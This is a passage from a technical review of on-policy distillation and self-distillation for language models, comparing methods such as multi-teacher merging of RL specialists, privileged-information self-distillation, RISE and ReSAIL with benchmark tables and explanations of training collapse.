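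On-policy distillation succeeded where fine-tuning on the original model's own answers had failed. In a separate test, Thinking Machines fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on its own unfiltered samples, which should change nothing on average, but its IF-eval score fell at every practical learning rate. Thinking Machines attributes the drop to random shifts from the first batches, which move the model away from the version that wrote the samples while the samples stay fixed. In on-policy distillation, the teacher stays fixed and the student keeps generating new text, so if the student drifts, its probabilities differ from the teacher's and the next update pushes it back.

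Thinking Machines suggest alternating indefinitely between fine-tuning to add knowledge and distillation to restore behaviour. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a Chinese model for programming and agent tasks, describes a similar repair within a single training pipeline. The model went through SFT and then separate RL stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general behaviour, and at each stage it risked losing some of what it had learned earlier. In a final stage, the last checkpoints of the preceding stages served as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) calls such a teacher "a memory of a previous training stage".

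GLM-5's reasoning RL used 32 answers per question. The final stage needed only one, so a batch of 1,024 answers could cover 1,024 questions. *GLM-5* says this stage swiftly recovers earlier skills but gives no scores from before and after it. The main evidence for recovery is therefore Thinking Machines' experiment, which is small but includes the right comparisons.

### Merging specialists

An earlier checkpoint can only restore old skills. To add new ones, developers can train several specialists and distil them all into one model. They do this because it is hard to train one model on many subjects with RL. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), a report from the chip company NVIDIA, notes that when a single run mixes the subjects, each supplies only a small part of every batch, which weakens its training signal and makes the subjects hard to balance. Training on them one after another lets the early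 skills decay.

*MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from Xiaomi, gave the alternative its name, multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD). Developers train one broad SFT checkpoint, then make several copies and train each with RL on one subject. Another copy of the SFT checkpoint becomes the student, which answers prompts from every subject. The copy trained on a prompt's subject scores the student's answer.

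Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, compared this method with the alternatives, using Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base and three subjects: maths, following instructions, and software repair. Every method started from the same SFT checkpoint. A normalised score of 0 means no improvement on that checkpoint, and 1 means matching the specialist. The scores by subject follow from the published accuracies:

| Method | Maths | Instructions | Software | Average |
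|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-policy distillation (MOPD) | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.937 |
| Joint RL on all subjects | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.73 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.857 |
| SFT on text the specialists wrote | 0.81 | 1.01 | 0.65 | 0.824 |
| RL on one subject after another | 0.57 | 0.98 | 0.78 | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.328 |

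Averaging probably did poorly because an average of three specialists contains only a third of the change that each one made to the SFT weights. Consistent with this, the average achieved about a third of the benefit. Adding the changes together avoids this dilution and works much better, though the result depends on the scaling factor for each change.

MOPD's lead over joint RL is uncertain. Ma and colleagues ran SWE-bench Verified, a software test with 500 tasks, only once. MOPD solved 50.4% of the tasks and joint RL 48.8%, a difference of eight tasks, which chance could easily produce. That difference accounts for about three-fifths of MOPD's lead in the average score. The comparison with SFT on the specialists' text is more informative, because both methods use the same teachers. Training on the text was enough for following instructions but transferred only 65% of the gain in software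 repair. A software-repair agent may take up to 50 turns, which gives small errors more time to compound, but a single run of the test can't show whether they caused the shortfall.

Ma and colleagues also report that MOPD needed only about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per subject to reach its plateau in instructions and software, while joint RL needed 150,000 to 180,000. But training each specialist had already taken 150,000 to 175,000 samples, so MOPD used more samples in total than joint RL. Its practical advantage is that separate teams can train the specialists at the same time, and a failed run affects only one specialist. Ma and colleagues then trained new specialists from the merged student and distilled again, which raised the score somewhat further.

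The method carried over to much larger models. The table gives scores for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, which has 309 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion:

| Model and test | Student before | Teacher | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, AIME 2025 | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 |
| MiMo, SWE-bench Verified | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 |
| MiMo, BrowseComp (hard web searches) | 42.5 | 51.7 | 45.4 |
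| Nemotron, Terminal Bench 2.0 (command-line tasks) | 44.5 | 50.0 | 54.0 |
| Nemotron, SWE-bench Verified | 65.8 | 72.5 | 71.7 |
| Nemotron, Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 25.6 | 32.1 | 26.7 |

NVIDIA distilled more than ten specialists in two passes, and the last column shows the result after both. On most tests, the student closed more than two-thirds of the gap to the teacher.

Each model beat its teacher on at least one test, which a student that merely copied its teacher could never do. On Terminal Bench, NVIDIA found that the student's lead was largest in data-science tasks and suspects that it had learned something useful from the specialist in office work. Xiaomi also adds an ordinary RL reward to the distillation advantage by default, so its student can gain from correct answers to which the teacher assigns low probability.

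Both companies used the starting student as the teacher in areas where they had no better specialist. Its advantages are all zero at first, and it affects training only once training on the other teachers has changed the student's behaviour in that area. It only partly preserves the student's original behaviour. With the starting student as teacher, MiMo's score on a creative-writing test fell from 90.1 to 86.2, while its score on hard general prompts rose from 50.0 to 54.1. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a later NVIDIA model whose training still reserves 10% of one distillation stage for this kind of teacher.

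According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), most leading laboratories had adopted some version of this merging by July 2026. Their teachers are usually no larger than the student and come from the same base model. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company Upstage, describes merging twelve specialists. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) describes a recipe in which developers first merge the checkpoints' weights and use the result as the student, so distillation starts from a model that already has part of each skill.

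### One token or the whole vocabulary

The advantage formula uses only the token the student wrote, so it takes little compute but is noisy. In the earlier example, the student wrote "add". If the only alternative was "multiply", with a probability of 50% under the student and 95% under the teacher, then the advantage is −2.30 for "add" and +0.64 for "multiply". The average of the two, −0.83, is the negative of the true KL divergence, but any one sample is far from it. A trainer who has the teacher's probabilities for every possible token can compute the gradient at that position exactly.

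*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the one-token estimate often makes training unstable, so DeepSeek used the full vocabulary to merge more than ten specialists. Because storing the probabilities of over 100,000 possible tokens at every position is impractical, DeepSeek stores each teacher's last internal vector and recomputes the probabilities from it when needed. It also sorts the training samples by teacher, so that only one teacher's output layer has to be in memory at a time.

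A cheaper compromise covers only the *k* tokens that the teacher considers most likely, but cutting the sum short introduces an error. For a single token with teacher probability *q*, the term π log(π/q) is smallest at π = q/e, so the student would settle at about 37% of the teacher's probability and move the rest to tokens outside the list. Ma and colleagues correct this with two extra terms:

$$\sum_{v\,\in\,\text{top-}k}\Big[\pi_\theta(v)\log\frac{\pi_\theta(v)}{\pi_T(v)} - \pi_\theta(v) + \pi_T(v)\Big].$$

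The slope with respect to π is now log(π/q), which is zero exactly where the student matches the teacher.

The published results don't favour one choice. With *k* = 64, Ma and colleagues got an average score of 0.909, compared with 0.937 for the one-token version, and the two training curves nearly overlapped. NVIDIA found that matching more of the distribution gave consistently worse results on some agent tasks, including Terminal Bench. Its explanation is that a teacher's full distribution becomes unreliable on text unlike what the teacher would generate. *OvisOCR3 Technical Report* (2026) found the opposite result for a 0.8-billion-parameter student trained to read documents, and suggests that a small model benefits from learning how the teacher ranks several candidates. If NVIDIA's explanation is right, the best choice depends on how closely the student's text resembles the teacher's.

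### Why a stronger teacher can do worse

Ma and colleagues tested this resemblance directly. They kept the specialists for instructions and software but replaced the maths specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at maths. The student's maths got worse:

| Maths teacher and loss | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation (SFT checkpoint) | 45.4 | 54.5 |
| Same-origin specialist, one token | 51.5 | 65.3 |
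| Same-origin specialist, top 64 tokens | 51.8 | 64.8 |
| Larger outside model, one token | 45.6 | 51.6 |
| Larger outside model, top 64 tokens | 0.9 | 0.4 |

In the last case, training broke down around step 18. With the one-token loss, the decline was gradual and the student's output became less varied.

At the start, the KL divergence between student and teacher was about 0.04 per token for the specialist and 0.19 for the outside model. Over a 100-token passage, these add up to 4 and 19, so the specialist would typically assign the student's passage about 1/55 of the probability that the student did, and the outside model less than a hundred-millionth. A teacher has had little training in predicting what comes next in text so unlike its own.

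The advantage also stops meaning the same thing. Let π_T0 be the model that the teacher was before its own RL. Then

$$\log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta} = \log\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_{T0}} + \log\frac{\pi_{T0}}{\pi_\theta}.$$

In the ideal case, the first term measures how much a token helps or harms the answer. The second measures differences in habit between the two starting models, such as whether they begin a step with "So" or "Therefore". For a same-origin teacher, the second term is zero at the start. An outside teacher penalises harmless phrasing as well as mistakes, and a long answer contains far more phrasing than mistakes.

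Ma and colleagues tested only one subject and changed the teacher's size and training together, so their test doesn't show that an outside teacher must fail. Large teachers have taught small students well. Thinking Machines cite a result from the team behind Qwen3, in which a student already trained on teacher-written text scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU-hours of RL. The same student reached 74.4% when it was instead trained for 1,800 GPU-hours with on-policy distillation from a larger model. Its earlier training on teacher-written text presumably led it to write in a way that the larger model could evaluate.

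Conversely, sharing a base model isn't enough. NVIDIA developed its student and many of its specialists in parallel, with different SFT data, and found that distilling the specialists directly into the student gave poor results. It added a brief warm-up of SFT on data from the teachers' training. On GDPval, a test of office work, distillation raised the student's score from 28.9 to 35.3 without the warm-up and to 46.7 with it, close to the teacher's 49.5. On BrowseComp, the score rose from 31.0 to 33.0 without the warm-up and to 44.4 with it. NVIDIA's comparison has no score for the student after the warm-up alone, so some of this gain may come from the SFT itself and not from better scoring by the teachers.

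### What the student never writes

On Humanity's Last Exam, the warm-up made almost no difference. Nemotron closed only 17% of the gap to its teacher, even though the teacher had started from the student. The teacher had since trained on 40 billion tokens of SFT data, mostly reasoning written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model from another company, and then had more RL. NVIDIA concludes that the teacher had learned lines of reasoning that the student rarely produces, so this reasoning seldom appears in the text the teacher scores.

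MiMo-V2-Flash shows the same weakness on BrowseComp, the only test in Xiaomi's comparison where the best teacher came from SFT instead of RL. The student closed about a third of the gap there, compared with almost 90% on SWE-bench Verified. Two cases are limited evidence, and Nemotron did better on BrowseComp after its warm-up, but both cases fit how the method works. If the student never samples the teacher's route to a solution, the teacher can lower the probability of the student's own route but can't demonstrate the better one.

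Ordinary RL has the same limit. Thinking Machines recommend SFT first for such skills, because SFT can raise the probability of tokens that the student would almost never write. The student needs less SFT first if its teacher was trained with RL from the same starting point, because the teacher's skills grew out of answers that the starting model could already produce occasionally.

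## The model as its own teacher when given extra information

A single checkpoint can be both teacher and student if its prompt as teacher contains useful information that its prompt as student leaves out, such as a worked solution or an error message. This gives the teacher the advantage it needs over the student. Researchers call the extra information privileged information, and they call the method self-distillation.

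### One set of weights, two prompts

Let *x* be a problem and *c* the privileged information. The training step is that of on-policy distillation, usually with the reverse KL divergence or a similar measure, except that one model fills both roles. As student, it reads only *x* and writes an answer *y*. As teacher, it scores the same answer with *c* added to its prompt. The token at position *t* therefore gets the score

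$$A_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

The trainer treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed targets. Otherwise, an update could shrink the difference by making the model ignore *c*.

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns the average of a list, and the student writes `return sum(xs) / len(xs)`. The test suite tries an empty list, and the program stops with "ZeroDivisionError: division by zero". The teacher's prompt then contains the task, this message and a request to solve the task correctly. The probabilities might change like this:

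| Token | Without the message | With the message | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "return", at the start of the function body | 0.80 | 0.10 | −2.08 |
| "if", in the same place (not written) | 0.15 | 0.85 | +1.73 |
| "sum", after "return" | 0.95 | 0.93 | −0.02 |
| "len", after the division sign | 0.97 | 0.60 | −0.48 |

The error message doesn't contain the fix, but it makes a check for an empty list much more likely, and that check usually begins with "if". Training moves the student's probability from "return" to "if" and hardly changes the probability of "sum". The student becomes more likely to write the check next time, even without an error message in its prompt.

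The request for a correct solution matters because an error message about division suggests that a faulty division comes next. Without the request, a model might only predict which program caused the message, and it would then give the mistake a higher probability.

In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen3-8B for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to *n*, and then told it not to include *n*. With that feedback in the prompt, the model gave lower probabilities to a few tokens of its first attempt, where the mistake was, and nearly the same probabilities as before to most of the others.

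### Four kinds of extra information

The teacher in Hübotter and colleagues' method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), sees feedback from the environment. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), in which the teacher sees an expert's response to the same question. *Self-Distilled Reasoner* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the teacher a reference solution and calls the method on-policy self-distillation (OPSD). In *Self-Distillation Zero* (He, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), the teacher sees only the student's own attempt and whether that attempt was correct.

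| Method | Main result | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| SDFT | One model learned three tasks in turn and kept the earlier ones | With SFT, performance on each task fell once training on the next began |
| SDPO | 48.8% on LiveCodeBench v6 (Qwen3-8B) | 41.2% with an improved GRPO |
| OPSD | Higher scores on three competition-maths tests after equally many steps, with training answers capped at 1,024 tokens (Qwen3-1.7B) | GRPO, with answers of up to 16,000 tokens |
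| Self-Distillation Zero | 60.3% on average over eight maths and programming tests (Qwen3-4B-Instruct) | 53.1% with GRPO, 54.3% with SFT on correct samples |

SDFT needs no verifier. To explain why, Shenfeld and colleagues take the formula for the ideal RL policy and solve it for the reward. Up to a constant, the reward equals β times the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under that policy and its probability under the original model. If a model that sees a demonstration behaves like the ideal policy, comparing its probabilities with and without the demonstration gives the reward, so nobody has to specify one.

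For this to work, the teacher must perform well and stay close to the original model. On a test of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 42% of the time without demonstrations and 100% with them. The perfect score is weak evidence because each demonstration answers the question being tested. Shenfeld and colleagues read 50 of the teacher's reasoning texts and found them all valid, but a model can write valid reasoning for an answer it already has. Their distance measurement is more informative. The teacher's KL divergence from the original model was 0.68 nats, compared with 1.26 for a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, so imitating the teacher should disturb the model's other skills less.

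SDPO can also work when the environment reports only right or wrong, by showing the teacher a correct attempt from the same group as the failed one. Across five science and tool-use tasks and two models, SDPO averaged 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. After five hours of training, Qwen3-8B scored higher with SDPO than with GRPO in chemistry (80.9% vs. 74.5%) but lower in biology (56.8% vs. 59.9%).

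Error messages can help most when every attempt fails. The rewards are then all zero, so GRPO has nothing to learn from, but the error messages still differ between attempts. Hübotter and colleagues trained on individual programming questions for which the base model's pass@64 was below 3%. SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling to find solutions. This result is consistent with the limits on a model learning only from its own successes, because the test suite supplies information that the model did not generate.

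OPSD requires a written solution for every problem. STaR also shows the model an answer, but it trains the model on the justifications it then writes, whereas OPSD uses only the teacher's probabilities on the student's text. *B-OPSD* (2026) replaces the reference solution with a short brief that the model writes about each problem for the teacher, and reports that such briefs can be useful. The briefs contain nothing from outside the model, so any benefit must come from changing how the model approaches the problem.

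He and colleagues found that self-distillation barely helped unless they first fine-tuned their model to use its extra information. They sampled attempts, told the model whether each was right, and asked it to rephrase the right ones and start over on the wrong ones. They fine-tuned the model on 6,000 cases in which the second answer was correct, then froze a copy as the teacher and began self-distillation. A second attempt raised the original model's score on AIME 2024 by 1.1 points and the fine-tuned model's by 5.0.

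Fine-tuning also produced most of the improvement, raising the average score from 49.8% to 57.6%. Self-distillation added the remaining 2.7 points and roughly halved the length of the answers. The fine-tuned model often made a false start and then corrected itself, but after self-distillation it more often avoided the mistake.

### When the student cannot see what the teacher sees

Self-distillation can raise accuracy quickly and then degrade the model. In *Self-Distilled RLVR*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a model for images and text, with OPSD alone. Its accuracy peaked within 10 to 20 steps and then fell, while the model increasingly referred to information it didn't have. In one answer, it contradicted its own calculation by writing that "the reference solution says" no, although its prompt contained no reference solution.

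Yang and colleagues trace this to a part of the loss that the student can't remove. Suppose half of the reference solutions to a kind of problem begin with algebra and half with a diagram, and the problem gives no clue which. A teacher that sees the solution predicts its opening with near certainty, but the student can do no better than give each opening 50%. Its loss at that token stays at log 2, or about 0.69. In general, for the KL divergence from teacher to student, averaged over the possible reference solutions *R*,

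$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{OPSD}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(\bar\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_S\big) + I(Y_t; R \mid X, Y_{<t}),$$

where π̄_T is the average of the teacher's predictions over those solutions. The last term measures how much the teacher's next token depends on the particular solution it saw, and it doesn't depend on the student's weights.

The pulls towards algebra and towards diagrams cancel on average, but each update pulls towards one particular solution. Early in training, learning the average teacher outweighs these pulls. Once the student is close to that average, these pulls are most of what remains, and the model can reduce its loss further only by memorising which solution goes with which problem. The equation proves that the loss has a floor, but not that the remaining updates cause the references to unseen solutions. The timing supports that explanation, because the KL divergence stopped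 falling after the first few steps and the references became more frequent over the next hundred. In ordinary on-policy distillation, where teacher and student see the same prompt, the divergence fell steadily.

Other experiments also report early gains followed by collapse. *DOPD* (2026) calls this a "privilege illusion", in which the teacher appears more skilled only because it has more information. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), OPSD made an agent based on Qwen3-4B almost random. Its output entropy rose from 0.009 to 1.27 in 12 steps, and its validation score fell from 13.3% at step 5 to zero at step 15. In *DOPD*, entropy collapsed instead, so the damage can involve too much randomness or too little.

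Models that reason at length before answering seem especially vulnerable. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, reports relative losses of up to 17% on such models and argues that privileged information is riskier the more of the solution it reveals. In experiments by He and colleagues, SDFT also hurt Qwen3-4B on competition maths when the model reasoned at length during training. A likely reason is that a teacher with the solution in its prompt rarely needs the false starts and checks that the student still needs. According to the code release for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, words such as "wait" and "think" can show 6 to 15 times as much divergence as mathematical tokens and so dominate training, which is why Zhao and colleagues cap their contribution.

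The cap makes training more stable but doesn't remove the risk. In the same release, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on AIME 2024 without long reasoning rose from 26.4% to 49.7% in 50 steps, then fell to 38.3% by step 100. Qwen3-4B was still improving at step 150, so when to stop depends on the model.

Yang and colleagues' remedy uses the verifier to determine whether a token becomes more or less likely, and the privileged teacher to determine only by how much, so a token in a correct answer always gains probability, even if the teacher gives it a low probability. Their model's average score on five tests with images and text rose by 4.69 points, and it did better after 200 training steps than GRPO did after 400.

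### A teacher built from the direction of progress

Li, Yavuz and Joty (2026), in *RISE*, avoid privileged information altogether. If RL has just moved the model in a useful direction, they reason, a point slightly further in that direction could serve as the teacher. Each iteration runs GRPO, builds the teacher, and distils it into the student on the answers already sampled for GRPO. Extrapolating the weights gives

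$$\theta_{\text{teacher}} = \theta_{\text{anchor}} + b\,(\theta_{\text{now}} - \theta_{\text{anchor}}), \qquad b > 1,$$

where the anchor is the previous checkpoint or a moving average that trails behind the student. Li and colleagues also tried extrapolating the log-probabilities of tokens in the same way and rescaling them. If a choice between two tokens has gone from 50:50 to 60:40, a scale of *b* = 1.2 continues it to about 62:38.

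In the ideal case, this second version has the same effect as RL with the penalty reduced from β to β/*b*. Extrapolation changes ideal RL's factor of exp(reward/β) to exp(*b* × reward/β). With β = 0.5 and *b* = 1.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of 11.0 instead of 7.4. Li and colleagues agree that the method adds no information about the task. Any benefit must come from turning a noisy reward for the whole answer into a target for each token.

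Average accuracy on six maths tests was as follows, in per cent:

| Training | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 60.0 | 45.4 | 47.6 |
| GRPO with SDPO | 55.9 | 43.2 | 48.2 |
| Yang and colleagues' method | 59.8 | 43.2 | 45.9 |
| RISE, extrapolated probabilities | 62.5 | 50.2 | 56.4 |
| RISE, extrapolated weights | 62.7 | 49.2 | 53.7 |

Both RISE versions beat GRPO on all three models, and repeated runs on the two Qwen models gave similar leads. But the RISE versions took 1.3 to 1.6 times as long as GRPO. Every method made one pass over the data, so the comparison doesn't show how GRPO would do with equal time. The two methods with privileged teachers mostly did worse than GRPO. But when Li and colleagues trained another model on maths and science together, adding SDPO raised the science average from 45.5% to 47.0%. This fits Hübotter and colleagues' finding that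 SDPO helps on science questions, and suggests that its benefit doesn't carry over to competition maths.

RISE needs both RL and distillation. Without RL, each teacher extended the direction of the previous distillation step, and within 60 steps accuracy on MATH-500 fell to 2.4% while the answers grew to the maximum length. When Li and colleagues skipped distillation and used the extrapolated weights directly as the next model, Qwen3-8B averaged 60.3%, almost the same as with GRPO alone.

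The safe extrapolation distance also shrinks during training. Li and colleagues extrapolated saved GRPO checkpoints of Qwen3-1.7B from the base model and tested them on AIME 2024. Setting *b* = 2 raised the score by 7.3 points at step 50 but lowered it by 15 points at step 100. By step 200, even *b* = 1.5 lowered the score by 7.7 points. RISE therefore starts with *b* at 1.2 and lowers it towards 1.

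### Frozen, averaged or refreshed teachers

In self-distillation, the student's weights change during training, so the trainer has to choose which version to use as the teacher. If the teacher always has the latest weights, any drift in the student also moves the teacher, so nothing pulls the student back. According to the code release for *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, this may make training unstable.

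OPSD's teacher is instead a frozen copy of the starting model, as *Privileged Solutions or Context-Induced Teacher Behavior?* (2026) describes. Zhao and colleagues keep the original weights fixed and train a small set of added weights, so they can recover the teacher by switching them off. A frozen teacher is stable, but it never gets better at using the privileged information.

SDFT and SDPO can use a moving average of the student's weights as a compromise. After each update, the trainer sets

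$$\theta_T \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,\theta_T + \eta\,\theta_S .$$

With η = 0.05, the teacher takes on 5% of a lasting change in the student after one update, 40% after ten and 92% after fifty. A brief error that later updates reverse hardly affects the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues found that mixing the current teacher with the original one also stabilised training.

In Self-Distillation Zero, He and colleagues tested a periodic refresh of the teacher. With a frozen teacher, the model stopped improving at around step 400 on a set of competition problems. After one pass over the data, they copied the student's weights into the teacher and continued training. The model gained at least three more percentage points and had not levelled off by the end of the run. The refresh could help because self-distillation had preserved the model's ability to improve on its first attempt, which the teaching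 relied on. On AIME 2024, a second attempt by the student added 5.3 points, compared with 5.0 for the frozen teacher, and the student's first attempt was also better. This was one refresh of one 4-billion-parameter model, so it shows that a refresh can restart progress, but not for how long.

### Why repeated rounds can degrade the teacher

Refreshing the teacher helps only if the new teacher can still use the extra information. *ReSAIL* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that agents can lose this ability over repeated rounds of self-distillation. In each round, an agent attempted tasks in a text simulation and then summarised each attempt as a plan or an analysis of what went wrong. A frozen copy of the agent received the summaries and taught the student, which did not receive them. The student then became both the agent and the teacher for the next round.

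Jin and colleagues used two existing methods, a version of SDPO and online experiential learning (OEL), and added their remedy, ReSAIL, to each. The following table gives success rates in per cent for OEL, on household tasks outside the training distribution:

| Method | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, OEL | 39.6 | 47.1 | 46.1 | 38.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, OEL with ReSAIL | 39.6 | 57.3 | 63.5 | 67.2 |
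| Qwen3-8B, OEL | 57.0 | 66.7 | 61.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, OEL with ReSAIL | 57.0 | 70.8 | 73.4 | 78.4 |

Without the remedy, both models ended below their starting scores. ReSAIL raised success after the third round by an average of 22.5 points across both base methods, both model sizes and three test sets.

ReSAIL changes the training in two ways. First, it concentrates on steps where the summary matters. At each step, the software compares the teacher's predictions with and without the summary, and on the household tasks only the 5% of steps with the largest differences count towards distillation. The trainer also balances the losses so that attempts with many selected steps don't dominate. Second, ReSAIL adds a penalty for losing the ability to use summaries:

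$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{distil}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_S(\cdot\mid h,c)\,\|\,\pi_T(\cdot\mid h,c)\big),$$

where *h* is the history of the task and λ is 0.5 for the household tasks. Ordinary self-distillation trains the student only without *c*. Both prompts use the same weights, however, so training one can damage the model's behaviour under the other.

To test this explanation, Jin and colleagues gave every checkpoint of the smaller model the same 128 tasks, with and without a fixed set of summaries. All the trained checkpoints here used the selection and balancing steps:

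| Checkpoint | Without summary | With summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 39.6 | 49.2 | +9.6 |
| No penalty, round 1 | 60.4 | 61.5 | +1.1 |
| No penalty, round 2 | 58.9 | 52.6 | −6.3 |
| No penalty, round 3 | 45.6 | 44.8 | −0.8 |
| Penalty, round 1 | 57.3 | 58.9 | +1.6 |
| Penalty, round 2 | 63.5 | 69.8 | +6.3 |
| Penalty, round 3 | 67.2 | 70.3 | +3.1 |

Without the penalty, success with summaries fell by nine points in the second round, while success without them barely changed. Success without summaries then fell sharply in the third round, as one would expect if the teacher got worse first and then made the student worse. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* reports the related finding that training an agent with guidance in its prompt could raise its success both with and without guidance, while training on the same attempts with the guidance removed from the prompt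 could make both collapse.

As a control, Jin and colleagues applied the same penalty to the student's behaviour without summaries. This student reached 65.9% after three rounds, compared with 67.2% for ReSAIL, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated tests. Much of the benefit may therefore come from keeping the student close to its previous version in general, rather than from specifically protecting its use of summaries. With summaries in the prompt, ReSAIL led the control by more, 70.3% to 62.2%, which could matter in later rounds. The fixed summaries came from the original model's attempts, so they may have become less useful as the agents improved.

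The two parts of the remedy work best together. Selection without balancing or a penalty gave 61.5% after the first round but 37.8% after the third, and the penalty alone reached 53.9%. The full method took 1.23 times as much computation as OEL in the first round. Jin and colleagues repeated the tests but not the training runs, so the reported variation doesn't show how much results would differ between training runs. They carried the latest weights into every round. Keeping the original checkpoint as the teacher instead would avoid the damage to its use of summaries, but that teacher would never improve.

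## How much each further round has gained

Developers have to run the loop more than once and test the model after every round to find out whether its gains build on each other. ReST-EM did this in 2023, restarting from the base model each round. In 2025, rStar-Math ran four rounds on small maths models, using tree search to find the solutions for training them, much as AlphaGo Zero had used it to find moves.

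Five studies from 2026 repeated their training with newer models, and they differ most in their choice of teacher. Two used versions of the student. Ma and colleagues, who merged specialists in maths, instructions and software, trained new specialists from the merged student and distilled those too. Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LoOPSD*, made a teacher by running some of the student's layers twice. Two other studies used outside models. Cao, Sathe and colleagues (2026), in *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents*, used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, used a larger model from the student's Qwen3 family. Shuai Bai, Tianyi Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-CUA*, combined "updated teacher policies" with human demonstrations, but they don't say in their description of the rounds whether those teachers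 were versions of the student.

| Study and test | Score at the start, then after each round | Teacher | Restart? | New prompts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, three subjects (1 = level of the first specialists) | 0, 0.937, 0.986 | Copies of the student after RL | No | Not reported |
| Fan and colleagues, GSM8K with 128 tokens of reasoning | 33.8% after round 1, 50.9% after round 6 | The student with some layers run twice | No | No |
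| Cao and colleagues, MATH | 55.5%, 58.6%, 61.2%, 62.1%, 61.0% | GPT-4.1 | No | No |
| Sun and colleagues, three programming tests | 29.0%, 40.5%, 40.8%, 41.0% | Qwen3-30B-A3B, never updated | No | Yes |
| Bai and colleagues, computer use | Published as a graph | Updated teacher models and people | Yes | Yes |

Only Ma et al. and Bai et al. gave the model itself more RL in the later rounds, so the other three series test repeated distillation rather than the whole loop of alternating supervised fine-tuning and RL.

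### When the teacher is a version of the student

The second round by Ma and colleagues is the closest match to the full loop. They took the student from the first round, gave one copy more RL in maths and another more RL in following instructions, and distilled both copies back into it. They trained no new software specialist, so the software score could change only through side effects. Averaging the two tests in each of the first two subjects gives these accuracies, in per cent:

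| Subject | SFT checkpoint | First specialist | Student, round 1 | Second specialist | Student, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 50.0 | 59.2 | 58.4 | 59.9 | 59.2 |
| Instructions | 63.4 | 87.0 | 85.9 | 88.6 | 87.6 |
| Software | 35.8 | 51.2 | 50.4 | none | 50.2 |

Most of the slowdown occurred in the RL stage, before distillation. The first RL stage raised the maths score by 9.3 points and the instructions score by 23.5, but the second raised them by only 1.5 and 2.7. This comparison assumes that the second specialists trained for about as long as the first. Distillation also passed on less of the RL gains in the second round, when the student picked up only about half of the maths specialist's improvement, compared with 91% in the first. After two rounds, the merged model was as good at maths as the first maths specialist.

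The maths gain is also uneven. The student's score rose by 2.0 points on AIME 2025 and fell by 0.4 on AIME 2026, and each test has only 30 problems. The drop in software is one task out of 500.

The layer-repeating method of Fan and colleagues gives the teacher an advantage without RL or privileged information. A language model normally passes each token through a stack of layers once, in a fixed order. Running a block of consecutive layers twice gives the model more computation per token, though its weights stay the same. In some places this makes the answers better and in others worse, so each round starts with a search:

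1. Try every possible block on 128 questions with known answers and keep the best 24 blocks.
2. Test those on another 872 questions and keep the best five.
3. Compare the five with the normal layer order on 100 further questions. Stop if none of them does better.
4. Freeze the winner as the teacher and run 200 updates of on-policy distillation, in which the student uses the normal order and the teacher scores its text.
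5. Search again, starting from the updated student, for up to ten rounds.

The distillation doesn't use the known answers. Each round uses them only to pick a block of consecutive layers. A network with 36 layers has 36 × 37/2 = 666 possible blocks, so the choice conveys at most about 9.4 bits from the answers per round. The rest of the improvement has to come from the extra computation.

Fan and colleagues ran six rounds on Qwen3-4B with a limit of 128 reasoning tokens per problem. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 33.8% after the first round to 50.9% after the sixth, an average of 3.4 points for each additional round. A control model had the same number of updates, but its teacher used the normal layer order. It reached 26.4%, so extra training alone doesn't explain the gain.

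This is the best evidence among the five that later rounds can keep adding a lot, but the later gains depend heavily on the token limit. With 400 tokens of reasoning, the same model went from 75.0% to 84.4% in the first round and finished at 89.8%, so the later rounds together added less than the first. For Qwen3-1.7B, the first round added 35.8 points and the later ones added 1.5. The models partly learned to answer well within a tight limit. The 4B model's average response shrank from 385 tokens to 300 as its accuracy rose, and a better score under such a limit doesn't show that the model can solve problems it couldn't already solve with a higher one.

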